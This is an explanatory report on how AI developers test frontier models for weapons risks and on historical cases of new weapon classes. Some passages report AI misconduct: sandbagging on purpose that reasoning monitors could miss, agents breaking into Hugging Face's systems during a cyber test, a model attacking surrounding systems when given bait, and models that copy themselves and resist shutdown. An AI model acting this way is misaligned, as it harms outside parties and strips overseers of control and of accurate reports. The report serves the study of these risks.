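# AI and the Invention of New Classes of Weapon: Assessing Threats Nobody Has Specified

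## Weapon categories and how AI models are tested for danger

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help somebody cause mass harm. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, run these tests before release. They work from a list of dangers, which usually includes chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sometimes nuclear and radiological weapons. If a company tests a new model against every weapon on its list and finds too little help to worry about, it has learned something about those weapons. Whether it has also learned anything about a weapon missing from the list depends on what the tests measure and how the list was compiled.

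### Where the list comes from

Weapons of mass destruction are the oldest part of the list. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, uses the term to mean nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. AI companies mostly use the label CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

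Bajema and Zarka asked specialists where AI might help at each stage of making such a weapon, from research through production to delivery. They called AI's effect so far evolution rather than revolution, partly because delivering a weapon and keeping control of it remain hard even for someone who has the dangerous material. Their judgement dates from September 2025, a year before the models discussed below. It also covers only familiar kinds of weapon, because they chose to study near-term developments and exclude speculative scenarios.

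Cyberattacks need no poison, germ or fissile material, and they came onto the list by another route. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the maker of ChatGPT decides which dangers to test for, the company tracks an ability closely if the risk meets five conditions:

- Someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- A test exists, or the company can build one, that follows the potential for that harm closely.
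- The harm is severe, which for OpenAI means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The damage is immediate, or beyond repair once it starts.

Cyber ability meets them because a model that automates attacks could multiply their number and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI gives another reason that does not apply to chemical weapons. A model good at breaking into computers might also get past the controls its developer uses to monitor and contain it, and the developer would then lose control of every other danger it tracks.

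In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to what it calls research categories, a lower tier than the one that covers malware, though few people would call nuclear weapons less dangerous. The company reasoned that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. A risk's place on the list therefore depends on what a company can describe and measure, as well as on how bad the harm would be.

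Law also shapes the list. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The framework has four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, is far lower than the older framework's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the older framework was on the way.

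### One assessment, step by step

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a biological assessment in enough detail to follow from beginning to end.

It starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. The threat here is an attack with a known biological or chemical agent by a novice, meaning someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. OpenAI assumes that laboratory work is the main obstacle for such a person. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which experienced scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down, and on working out why an experiment has failed.

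A company uses its threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High", which requires the safeguards before a model is released, and "Critical", which requires them while the model is still in development. For biology, the Critical level concerns models that can help experts or work without human involvement.

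OpenAI defines its thresholds in words, so it tests for them with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the ability it cares about. It fixes in advance a score on each proxy that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. For the novice threat model, it used four sets of questions. The first has 322 virology troubleshooting problems, and the model earns credit only by marking every true statement and no false one. The second asks how to fix errors that the question-writers planted in published laboratory protocols. The third is a multiple-choice set that covers tacit knowledge directly. For the fourth, scientists wrote out 52 unpublished procedures they had used themselves and devised three faults for each. OpenAI set the bar for the tacit-knowledge test at the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. For the other three, it set the bar at or near the 80th percentile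 of human experts.

| Test | Bar from human experts | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column concerns capability elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give. Companies train models to decline dangerous requests, so a raw score doesn't separate refusal from inability. OpenAI corrected for this by counting each refusal as a correct answer, and Astra passes the threshold on tacit knowledge only because of that choice. For its tests of expert-level danger, the company instead used a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse.

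Good elicitation also means running the model at its strongest settings and with the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Elicitation is easy to do badly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers. A newer difficulty is sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to do this, monitors that read its reasoning could fail to notice. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

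Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model over what other tools already give. OpenAI measures it against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date matters because, if each model were compared with last year's, a long series of small gains could add up to a large one without any single model showing much uplift.

The direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which some people attempt laboratory tasks with the model and others without it. OpenAI has drawn on such studies before, and it acknowledges that further ones may change its conclusion about Astra. The four question sets instead measure how the model compares with experts. Concluding that a model lets a novice do the work because it answers better than most virologists requires the hypothesis about tacit knowledge, which is probably the weakest part of the argument.

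In the last step, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior management then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI suspects that two of those three are now too easy to separate strong models from each other, so it called its decision to treat the model as High a precaution. That rating requires protections against misuse and theft of the model.

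Companies differ in how firmly they commit to such requirements. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic's version 3.0 policy of February 2026 is stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company promises a minimum set of protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. These include access and security controls, and classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful use.

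### Why everything hangs on the threat model

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show how much depends on the initial description of the threat. An official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system, and fears that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official then narrows the concern to insiders who already work as developers at the power station or the water company.

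That choice affects every later step. Insiders know their employer's network, so the ability to research a target from outside hardly matters and needs no test. The test instead covers the ability to move from one computer to the next inside the network, and the threshold is doing so with a high chance of escaping standard security software. If the official had worried about foreign criminals, the ability, the threshold and the test tasks would all have been different.

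The remaining steps also depend on the threat model. How hard testers should push a model depends on the skill and access of the attacker they have in mind. Uplift is undefined until testers specify who is using the model and what that person could do without it. OpenAI chooses safeguards by listing the plausible ways a particular harm could come about and matching protections to each.

Developers also revise thresholds when their understanding of the danger changes. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated AI research in July, both times "to better track the threat model of concern". Gekker and colleagues accept that it is often impossible to specify every threat model in advance, and they advise refining the set during testing. A low score is therefore evidence about a route to harm that someone has already described,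 and how far it applies to other routes is debatable.

### Misuse by people and harm by the model itself

In the biological assessment above, the danger comes from a person, but it can also come from the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers need to know both whether a model is capable of extreme harm and whether it has a propensity to cause it. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, while alignment evaluations test what it tends to do, such as whether it pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it, or resists being shut down. A model that behaves in these ways is misaligned. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

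A capability evaluation can inform assessments of both misuse and harmful actions a model takes on its own, but the two risks call for different safeguards. To limit misuse, a company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and reserve the riskiest functions for trusted users. These measures don't help much if the model acts harmfully without a malicious user. For that risk, the company relies on training the model to stay within its instructions, monitoring what it does and limiting what it has permission to access.

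Astra's cyber rating involved both kinds. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, it concluded that the model had reached that level, the first to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

By then OpenAI had seen AI agents cause harm without a malicious user. Agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In practice OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development,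 tightened controls, and then judged the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI also built a new test that uses bait to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the bait in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though OpenAI warns that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

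### What the strongest models can do in science

As of late 2026, the strongest models outperform most specialists on some scientific problems and still struggle with others. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, at its release in September, as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Astra scored 55.8% on the virology questions, while 36 human experts averaged 22.1%. It also does original research in computer security. In one test it discovered two unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and used them in an attack. Astra falls short in biological design. OpenAI gave it four prediction tasks with real laboratory data, three of them using unpublished results, and it scored below OpenAI's threshold on all four. When asked to predict how small changes to a human protein would alter its function, it scored 0.40, where the threshold was 0.60 and a perfect prediction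 would score 1. That task is narrower than designing something new, so OpenAI thinks the low score suggests that Astra's design ability is also limited. OpenAI expects to revise the thresholds, and it set those for the three newest tasks with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts.

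## What makes a class of weapon new

Astra's low score on the protein task is reassuring because skill in designing proteins could help someone create a new toxin. But a new toxin would still be a poison, and poison is one of the oldest weapons. Whether the toxin belongs to a new class of weapon depends on which part of a weapon has to be new.

### Degrees of novelty

A weapon class is a group of weapons that cause harm by the same basic mechanism, such as nuclear fission or infection. AI could contribute something new at four levels, from the least novel to the most:

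- It helps new people make a known weapon.
- It helps someone make a new agent within a known class, such as a poison that no chemist has made before.
- It helps someone combine known parts, or deliver them, in a new way.
- It helps someone find a new harmful mechanism.

A class of weapon is new only if its mechanism falls outside every category that developers now track. Less novel weapons can be just as deadly. If thousands of people could make a known pathogen, they might well do more harm than one laboratory with an exotic device that nobody else can build.

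Researchers who study AI and biological weapons often use a rougher division. According to Bajema and Zarka, they contrast uplift for novices with "raising the ceiling", which means extending what experts and well-funded states can do. Uplift for novices mostly gives more people access to known weapons. Raising the ceiling could mean a new pathogen or just a slightly more efficient warhead, so a test for it isn't necessarily a test for novelty.

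Experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed complained that risk analysts expect too much originality from attackers. Most terrorists and many states have stuck to methods they already knew, because an untested weapon may fail. Attackers also weigh unconventional weapons against conventional ones, which are usually easier to acquire and control. This is a good reason to expect new attackers to use familiar weapons before anyone uses stranger ones. It is weaker evidence about states with large research programmes, and it hardly applies to accidental discoveries, such as when German chemists researching insecticides found nerve agents in 1936.

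### Defining weapons by effect or by mechanism

The label CBRN sorts weapons by mechanism. The United Nations has an older definition of weapons of mass destruction that also considers how much damage they do. In 1948, its Commission for Conventional Armaments, which dealt with weapons such as guns and bombs, had to decide what lay outside its remit. The commission's definition, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes, lists atomic explosives, radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, then adds "any weapons developed in the future" whose destructive effect is comparable to that of the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed. According to the Office's *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), the commission foresaw that somebody might invent new types.

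Franklin A. Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed a definition to the commission without a list of weapons. TIME's *ARMAMENTS* reported that it would have included any invention that could kill and destroy "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake".

A definition by effect can cover a weapon that nobody has thought of, which the CBRN categories can't. But nobody can apply it without knowing roughly what the weapon does. Testers also can't work out from it what to test, whereas a tester worried about biological weapons knows to ask about pathogens and laboratory work. The threshold in the 1948 definition is also vague, because a future weapon qualifies if its destructive effect is comparable to that of any weapon listed, and a radiological weapon might kill very few people.

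Governments still rely on this definition. The General Assembly passed a resolution on new weapons of mass destruction every three years from 1996 to 2017. The UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017) cites the 1948 text and reaffirms the need for effective measures to prevent new types from emerging. But its request is narrower than that. It asks the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum for negotiating arms treaties, to keep the matter under review and, when necessary, to recommend negotiations on "identified types of such weapons". So although the definition is open-ended, negotiations don't begin until someone has identified the weapon. In November 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted another resolution on the subject. Belarus had proposed it, and its Foreign Ministry counted 177 countries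 in support, according to SB News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's highest threshold resembles a definition of a new kind of weapon. Its 2025 framework reserves "Critical" for abilities that carry a real risk of creating "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent", where a threat vector is a route by which harm could come about. "High" abilities significantly increase the danger along existing routes. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says Critical abilities could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to severe harm.

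This general definition depends on precedent, but testers use a specific threshold for each area that OpenAI tracks, and those thresholds are looser about what has to be new. For biological and chemical weapons, a model can reach the Critical level in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as one comparable to a new member of the US health authorities' most dangerous class of biological agents. Or, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete every step of making a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention. Authorities already know about regulated agents, so in that case the new element is the automation.

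OpenAI's first Critical rating also concerned a known method of attack. OpenAI gave Astra that rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Human hackers have exploited unknown flaws for decades, but there is no ready precedent for this autonomy and scale. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published when it first suspected that Astra might reach this level, stressed monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Those precautions suit a system that could carry out familiar attacks by itself.

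OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, a category that involves no weapon. A model reaches the Critical level in this category if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be several months in which each generation of models took a fifth as long to produce as in 2024. OpenAI fears that new abilities and risks could then emerge faster than it could identify them. Of OpenAI's thresholds, this one comes closest to addressing threats that nobody has described, but it concerns only how fast they might arrive.

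So a model can be Critical without making any new class of weapon possible. A model might also help someone invent a weapon unrelated to biology, chemistry or computing and stay below every specific threshold, even though the general definition would cover this case. OpenAI reviews its list of areas periodically. In May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, though the rewrite that Constantin reported may change the wording.

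### Five hard cases

An atomic bomb gets the same classification under each definition. The definitions are harder to apply to nerve agents in 1936, a toxin designed with AI, a mass attack by cheap drones, a computer program that spreads by itself, and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

| Case | How it causes harm | What is new | 1948 UN definition | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
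|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents in 1936 | Poisoning | The agent | Covered as a lethal chemical weapon | Probably Critical |
| AI-designed toxin | Poisoning | The agent | Covered if lethal | Critical if dangerous enough |
| Massed cheap drones | Explosion or impact | The combination and delivery | Covered only if the destruction is comparable | No tracked category |
| Self-spreading program | Disruption of computers and whatever depends on them | Little, unless it can adapt and sustain itself | Covered only if the destruction is comparable | Cybersecurity, or a research category |
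| Mirror bacteria | Infection | The agent, and perhaps how it escapes the body's defences | Covered as a biological weapon if lethal | Probably Critical |

One problem with sorting weapons by mechanism is that people can describe a mechanism broadly or narrowly. Described broadly, nerve agents were another kind of poison gas, so they fell under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had already banned the use of poisonous gases in war. Described narrowly, they were new, and doctors needed new treatments for them, because they attack the nervous system, while the best-known gases of the First World War choked or blistered their victims.

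An AI-designed toxin raises the same difficulty. Bajema and Zarka list novel toxins among the possible uses of generative AI, along with chemical compounds designed to evade controls and detection. Such a compound would belong to a familiar class but still get past controls based on lists of known substances. AI companies that write about novel chemical and biological weapons, as Anthropic does in one of its thresholds, usually mean new agents like these, whose basic mechanism is old.

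A drone that carries explosives kills in the same way as an artillery shell, so by mechanism it is a conventional weapon. But an attack by a very large number of them might kill as many people as some weapons of mass destruction. Whether the 1948 definition would then apply depends on whether the weapon is the single drone or the whole fleet, which is unclear from the text. OpenAI has no tracked category for drones, although an attack that killed thousands would meet its definition of severe harm.

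Programs that copy themselves between computers have caused damage since the 1980s, and an ordinary one is plainly a cyber threat. An AI system that spread this way could be harder to classify. OpenAI has a research category called Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, for a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, the model does this without using the abilities that the company tracks elsewhere. This makes the category the closest in the framework to a novel weapon class, though it may be a stretch to call the model a weapon if nobody is directing it. Whether it met the 1948 definition would depend largely on whether cutting off hospitals or power stations counts as destruction.

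Asking which existing tests, controls and defences would still work against a weapon is a more practical way to judge how new it is than asking which category it fits. A category is of limited use if the protections that go with it don't work. Mirror bacteria would harm people by infection, an ancient mechanism that every existing list of weapon types covers. They would still be very new by this measure, because many of the body's defences might fail to recognise them.

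### Novelty and ignorance

How new a weapon is and how much people know about it are separate matters. Nuclear weapons are about 80 years old, yet OpenAI keeps nuclear risk among its research categories, partly because of secrecy. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, but scientists have described in detail the danger they would pose. Knowledge also varies between groups. In the late 1930s, a few German chemists knew about nerve agents, but almost none of the potential victims did.

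What people know about a threat can be in one of four states:

- A threat is measured when somebody has written a threat model and built a test for it. OpenAI did this for a novice trying to make a known biological agent, when it gave Astra four sets of questions.
- A threat is described but not measured when somebody has worked out who could cause the harm and by what steps, but nobody has a good test. Several of OpenAI's research categories are in this state, and so, probably, are mirror bacteria.
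- A threat is foreseen in outline when people can name a technology or a kind of effect but can't fill in the steps. Most worries about weapons based on nanotechnology, which means engineering at the scale of molecules, are roughly here.
- A threat is unspecified when nobody has written a threat model for it, even in outline. Nobody can give a current example, because describing the threat would move it into another state.

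People use "unknown threat" loosely for everything from an untested danger to an unimagined one. From here on, it means an unspecified threat.

How well assessors can judge a threat depends on whether it has been measured, described but not measured, or foreseen only in outline. For a measured threat, they can run the test and compare the result with a threshold, subject to the usual problems with proxies and elicitation. For a threat that has been described but not measured, they can ask specialists which step is hardest and try to build a test for it. The obstacles are mostly unfinished work and sometimes secrecy. For a threat foreseen only in outline, assessors don't know which steps to test. They can still ask whether known physics allows the effect and what it might cost, and they can watch the field for progress, but their estimates will cover a wide range.

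None of these methods works for an unspecified threat, because each starts from at least a rough description of the threat. Assessors have to argue from indirect evidence instead. They might measure how good a model is at research in general, count how often new weapon classes have appeared, or look for limits on the harm any weapon could do. It is debatable whether such evidence amounts to an assessment of the threat.

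OpenAI's criteria require an identified causal path and a test, so they exclude unspecified threats. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the policy therefore covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. The first version of the framework explicitly mentioned "unknown unknowns". As Mowshowitz reads the second version, OpenAI will address them by revising the framework once they become known, which defeats the purpose of a category that did not require threats to be identified first.

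The objection seems right, since a revision helps only if somebody identifies the danger before it does serious harm. But a company can't use a threshold to trigger safeguards if nobody knows how to test it, so Mowshowitz's preferred category would need some other trigger. OpenAI does acknowledge, in a note to the framework, that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never occurred.

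## How earlier weapon classes were foreseen, missed or imagined

Several historical threats were once unspecified. A novelist described one weapon three decades early, and people spent money on two others that did not exist. In each case, the useful comparison is with what a well-informed assessor could have known at the time.

### The nuclear bomb

H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the story, a scientist learns to release the energy of atoms in 1933, and aircraft drop atomic bombs in a war in the 1950s. Wells had been reading about radium. Based on what physicists knew in 1914, a careful assessor could have said only that radioactive atoms hold far more energy than any chemical explosive, that they release it slowly, and that nobody knew how to speed up the release.

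By 1933, physicists could break up atoms with a particle accelerator, but they put in far more energy than they got back. On 11 September, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from transforming "these atoms" was "talking moonshine", as Today in Science History quotes *The Times*. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) considers the remark perfectly reasonable, though people often quote it as a great scientist's blunder. Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by an accelerator beam, which are a hopeless source of power. The blog also cites the historian John G. Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford understood the possibilities better than the remark suggests. Two days after the speech, *Marsh of Science* (1933), in New Zealand's Evening Star, left out this context and reported that experiments had proved all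 such hopes to be moonshine, when they had only ruled out one method.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, later recalled that reports of the speech annoyed him into looking for a way round it. He soon thought of the chain reaction, in which each atomic reaction sets off more than one other. He saw the military use and kept the idea secret, but he knew of no element that would behave in this way. An assessor who knew about the idea could have noted that such an element was needed and watched for its discovery.

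Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) recounts that Enrico Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. They thought they were making new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize for the supposed discovery in 1938. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested the right explanation in 1934, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the nucleus, in December 1938.

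After that, the danger was easy to see. In the previous six years, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a chain reaction. Once news of fission spread, three more physicists thought of it independently within about a week. Szilard wanted to ask two of them, Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him, and Joliot-Curie's team later decided to publish anyway. On 29 April 1939, the *New York Times* discussed the possibility of huge explosions, and on the same day German officials held a secret meeting about fission.

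Governments took longer, especially the American one. Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a warning to President Roosevelt, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* dates to 2 August 1939. The letter won support for a project, but according to Ord, a badly managed committee with few resources then ran it for three years. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government. They calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium of the right kind than people had supposed, so an aircraft could carry it. They also pointed out that Germany might be building one and that there was no effective defence, which made the memorandum close to a complete threat model. Britain's follow-up report reached the head of the American committee, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from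 the British project, had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the project's last three years as in its first three, and tested a bomb in July 1945.

Many of the scientists who foresaw the atomic bomb and pressed for it badly misjudged their rivals. They believed they were in a race with Germany, which had decided in 1942 not to attempt a programme on that scale.

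### Nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for insecticides when he made tabun, the first nerve agent. The Collaborative for Health and Environment gives the date as 23 December 1936. Some German chemists had noticed in the early 1930s that related compounds could be poisonous, according to the University of Bristol's *A Brief History of Nerve Agents*. But many industrial chemicals are poisonous, so an assessor who read about this one clue would have had little reason to single these compounds out.

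A Nazi decree required people to report every invention with military potential, according to Jeffrey Lockwood, who wrote a book on insects as weapons. The German army learned of tabun through this decree, even though nobody had foreseen nerve agents. The army was also looking for something better than the gases of the First World War, so it recognized tabun's military value when Schrader demonstrated it. The army gave him a new laboratory, where he found sarin in 1938.

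The army began building a tabun factory in 1939, but production took more than two years to start, partly because tabun was so dangerous to handle, according to the University of Birmingham's *Nerve gas*. At least ten workers died at the plant. Germany still made over 10,000 tonnes in the second half of the war, according to the University of Bristol.

An assessor who insisted on understanding how a weapon works before taking it seriously would have been late to recognize the threat from nerve agents such as tabun. In Lockwood's account, German scientists were only beginning to understand in about 1944 why these chemicals were so lethal. The army didn't need the explanation, because tests had already shown what tabun could do.

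Britain and the United States missed almost all of this. They had chances to discover the German programme, but probably misread the evidence because they assumed that their own chemists were ahead. They grasped its extent only in 1945, when Germany was collapsing. Germany's leaders, for their part, wrongly assumed that the Allies had similar weapons. The University of Birmingham gives this as one reason why Germany never used its own, though historians still argue about it.

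### The hafnium bomb

A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus stuck in a high-energy state. One isomer of the metal hafnium holds far more energy than the same weight of chemical explosive, though less than the material in a nuclear bomb. It releases that energy over decades. People had speculated about exotic uses since at least the 1980s. In January 1999, a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine had made the isomer release its energy slightly faster. If this was true and could be done on a large scale, a new class of explosive might be possible. Collins later told a Pentagon panel that a golf ball of the material would hold as much energy as ten tons of explosive.

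The evidence was weak from the start. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) reports that the effect was a few per cent, less than three standard deviations above the background. Within weeks, other physicists pointed out that the effect required the nuclei to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory allowed, though they left open a remote possibility that an unknown process was helping. Peter Zimmerman recalls in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb* that the data looked to him mostly like noise. He was about to become chief scientist of the US arms control agency, and he asked JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, to review the claim. The group called the experiment "inconclusive, at best" and recommended a definitive test.

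Scientists from three national laboratories carried one out at Argonne, near Chicago. They found no effect, although their X-ray source was more than 100,000 times as intense as the dental machine, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001). Collins objected that their target's design had blocked the X-rays that mattered. They changed the target, repeated the experiment in 2002 and again found no effect. That September, a second review, by the Institute for Defense Analyses, concluded that the original paper should not have passed peer review. Collins's team meanwhile reported a stronger signal from a laboratory in Japan, but no independent group confirmed it.

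At the end of 2002, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, set up a panel to study how to produce the isomer in quantity. Its chairman invited Collins to the first meeting but refused to invite anyone from Argonne because, according to one panel member, it would be "too disruptive". Five panel members then asked for an independent review of the evidence but didn't get one. DARPA had budgeted $30 million for the work over two years, but cut this by about half in early 2004 as criticism grew. Later that year, both Armed Services Committees in Congress recommended refusing a request for another $4 million. The House committee, quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research*, was particularly sceptical of research into production before anyone had shown that the effect was real.

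The programme's supporters had reasons for backing it. Zimmerman recalls a briefing at which an intelligence official said that Russia had shown interest in isomers, and linked this to a large, expensive Russian site whose purpose nobody knew. The State Department put isomer weapons on its export control list although they were impossible at the time, arguing that less than seven years had passed between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. Officials had been slow to recognise the threat of the nuclear bomb, and that precedent was now used to justify belief in a false threat. Supporters also suggested that test-ban treaties wouldn't cover an isomer bomb, because it involved neither fission nor fusion and so wasn't legally a nuclear weapon. The department's lawyers rejected this, but the episode shows how defining weapons by their mechanism can make a new one attractive.

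An outsider could have settled the practical question without deciding who was right about the experiments. William Herrmannsfeldt, the physicist who led the protest on the panel, used Collins's own figures for how often X-rays triggered a release to calculate that a power source based on the isomer would take in more than six times the energy it gave out. He also calculated that an explosive chain reaction was impossible. These calculations are a small example of a bounding argument, because they limit what a weapon could do even if the disputed effect is real.

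Outsiders who didn't know about such calculations had a harder time judging the claim. *The (178m2)Hf Controversy*, a Livermore report written after both Argonne experiments, says that an outsider "has difficulty determining" whether there is an effect worth pursuing. A final government test didn't help them. Zimmerman and other critics had proposed safeguards, including controls to stop the experimenters from adjusting their instruments to favour a signal, but the organisers rejected all of Zimmerman's. An official later told panel members that the test had been a success, but the results were still unpublished in 2007. *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium* (Hartouni, 2008) concluded that later experiments had failed to verify the 1999 claim and that better theory made practical uses less likely.

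### Red mercury

Red mercury has an even weaker basis than the hafnium bomb, which at least had a disputed experiment behind it. Reports of a secret Soviet substance called red mercury began in the late 1980s. C. J. Chivers, who investigated the story for the *New York Times*, says in Fresh Air's *ISIS Is Trying To Create A Doomsday Bomb* (2015) that it can supposedly do almost anything, but above all provide a shortcut to a nuclear bomb. Sellers asked for hundreds of thousands of dollars a kilogram. When police seized samples, laboratories usually found ordinary mercury compounds, or mercury mixed with red dye.

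The red mercury story lasted partly because nuclear weapon designs are secret, so sellers could always say that the real recipe was classified. Buyers could also find a well-qualified expert who believed in it, since Samuel Cohen, an American physicist best known for the neutron bomb, insisted for years that red mercury was real. Chivers found that some believers take official denials as proof that the substance exists. According to a guest on Fresh Air, some Western officials think an intelligence service started the rumour to waste terrorists' time, but they admit they have no evidence.

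The hoax still did harm. Some people believed that landmines and mortar bombs contained small amounts of red mercury, and died trying to extract it. In 2015, a purchasing agent for the Islamic State was looking for it, and sent Chivers photographs of what he took to be a red mercury warhead. Assessors learned about the group's intentions from the search, but nothing about a new weapon.

### How long the warnings lasted

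The table gives dates for each case. A "credible mechanism" here means enough evidence to persuade most specialists that the weapon could work, even if they couldn't yet explain why.

| Case | First description | Credible mechanism | Working weapon | Who held the decisive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | 1914, in a novel | 1939, after the discovery of fission | 1945 | Physicists in several countries, mostly in the open until 1940 |
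| Nerve agents | 1936, by accident | 1936–37, in German army tests | About 1942 | A few German chemists and the army |
| Hafnium bomb | Speculation by the 1980s, specific claim in 1999 | None | None | Nuclear physicists, mostly in published work |
| Red mercury | Late 1980s | None | None | Weapons laboratories, and anyone able to analyse a sample |

The nuclear bomb came 31 years after the novel and about 12 after Szilard's idea, but less than seven after the discovery of fission. Tabun went from discovery to mass production in five or six years. The early description of the bomb was too vague to act on, so people had only a few years of usable warning. Most of that time went on engineering and building factories, which are hard to hide completely, although Germany did hide its nerve agent production. Two cases can't establish a typical interval, and both were state programmes, run during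 a war or the preparation for one, with money and labour that a small group wouldn't have.

### Dismissing a real threat and funding a false one

An assessor can dismiss a real threat or spend money on a false one. Demanding stronger evidence makes the first mistake more likely and the second less likely. The two mistakes also differ greatly in the harm they can do. DARPA's two-year hafnium budget was at most $30 million, while the Allies could have faced thousands of tonnes of a poison they had barely heard of. If being unprepared for a weapon would cost a thousand times as much as checking whether it is possible, a check that would let people prepare is worth paying for when the weapon has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real.

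That reasoning supports the first Argonne experiment but not what DARPA did next, because by the end of 2002 the effect had become much less likely to be real and the agency was moving on to a question that would cost more to answer. A programme based on a false effect also takes money from good projects, a complaint that *Superbomb* (2006), an article published on Military.com, made about hafnium. Herrmannsfeldt worried about how countries without nuclear weapons would react to well-publicised Pentagon plans for an isomer bomb.

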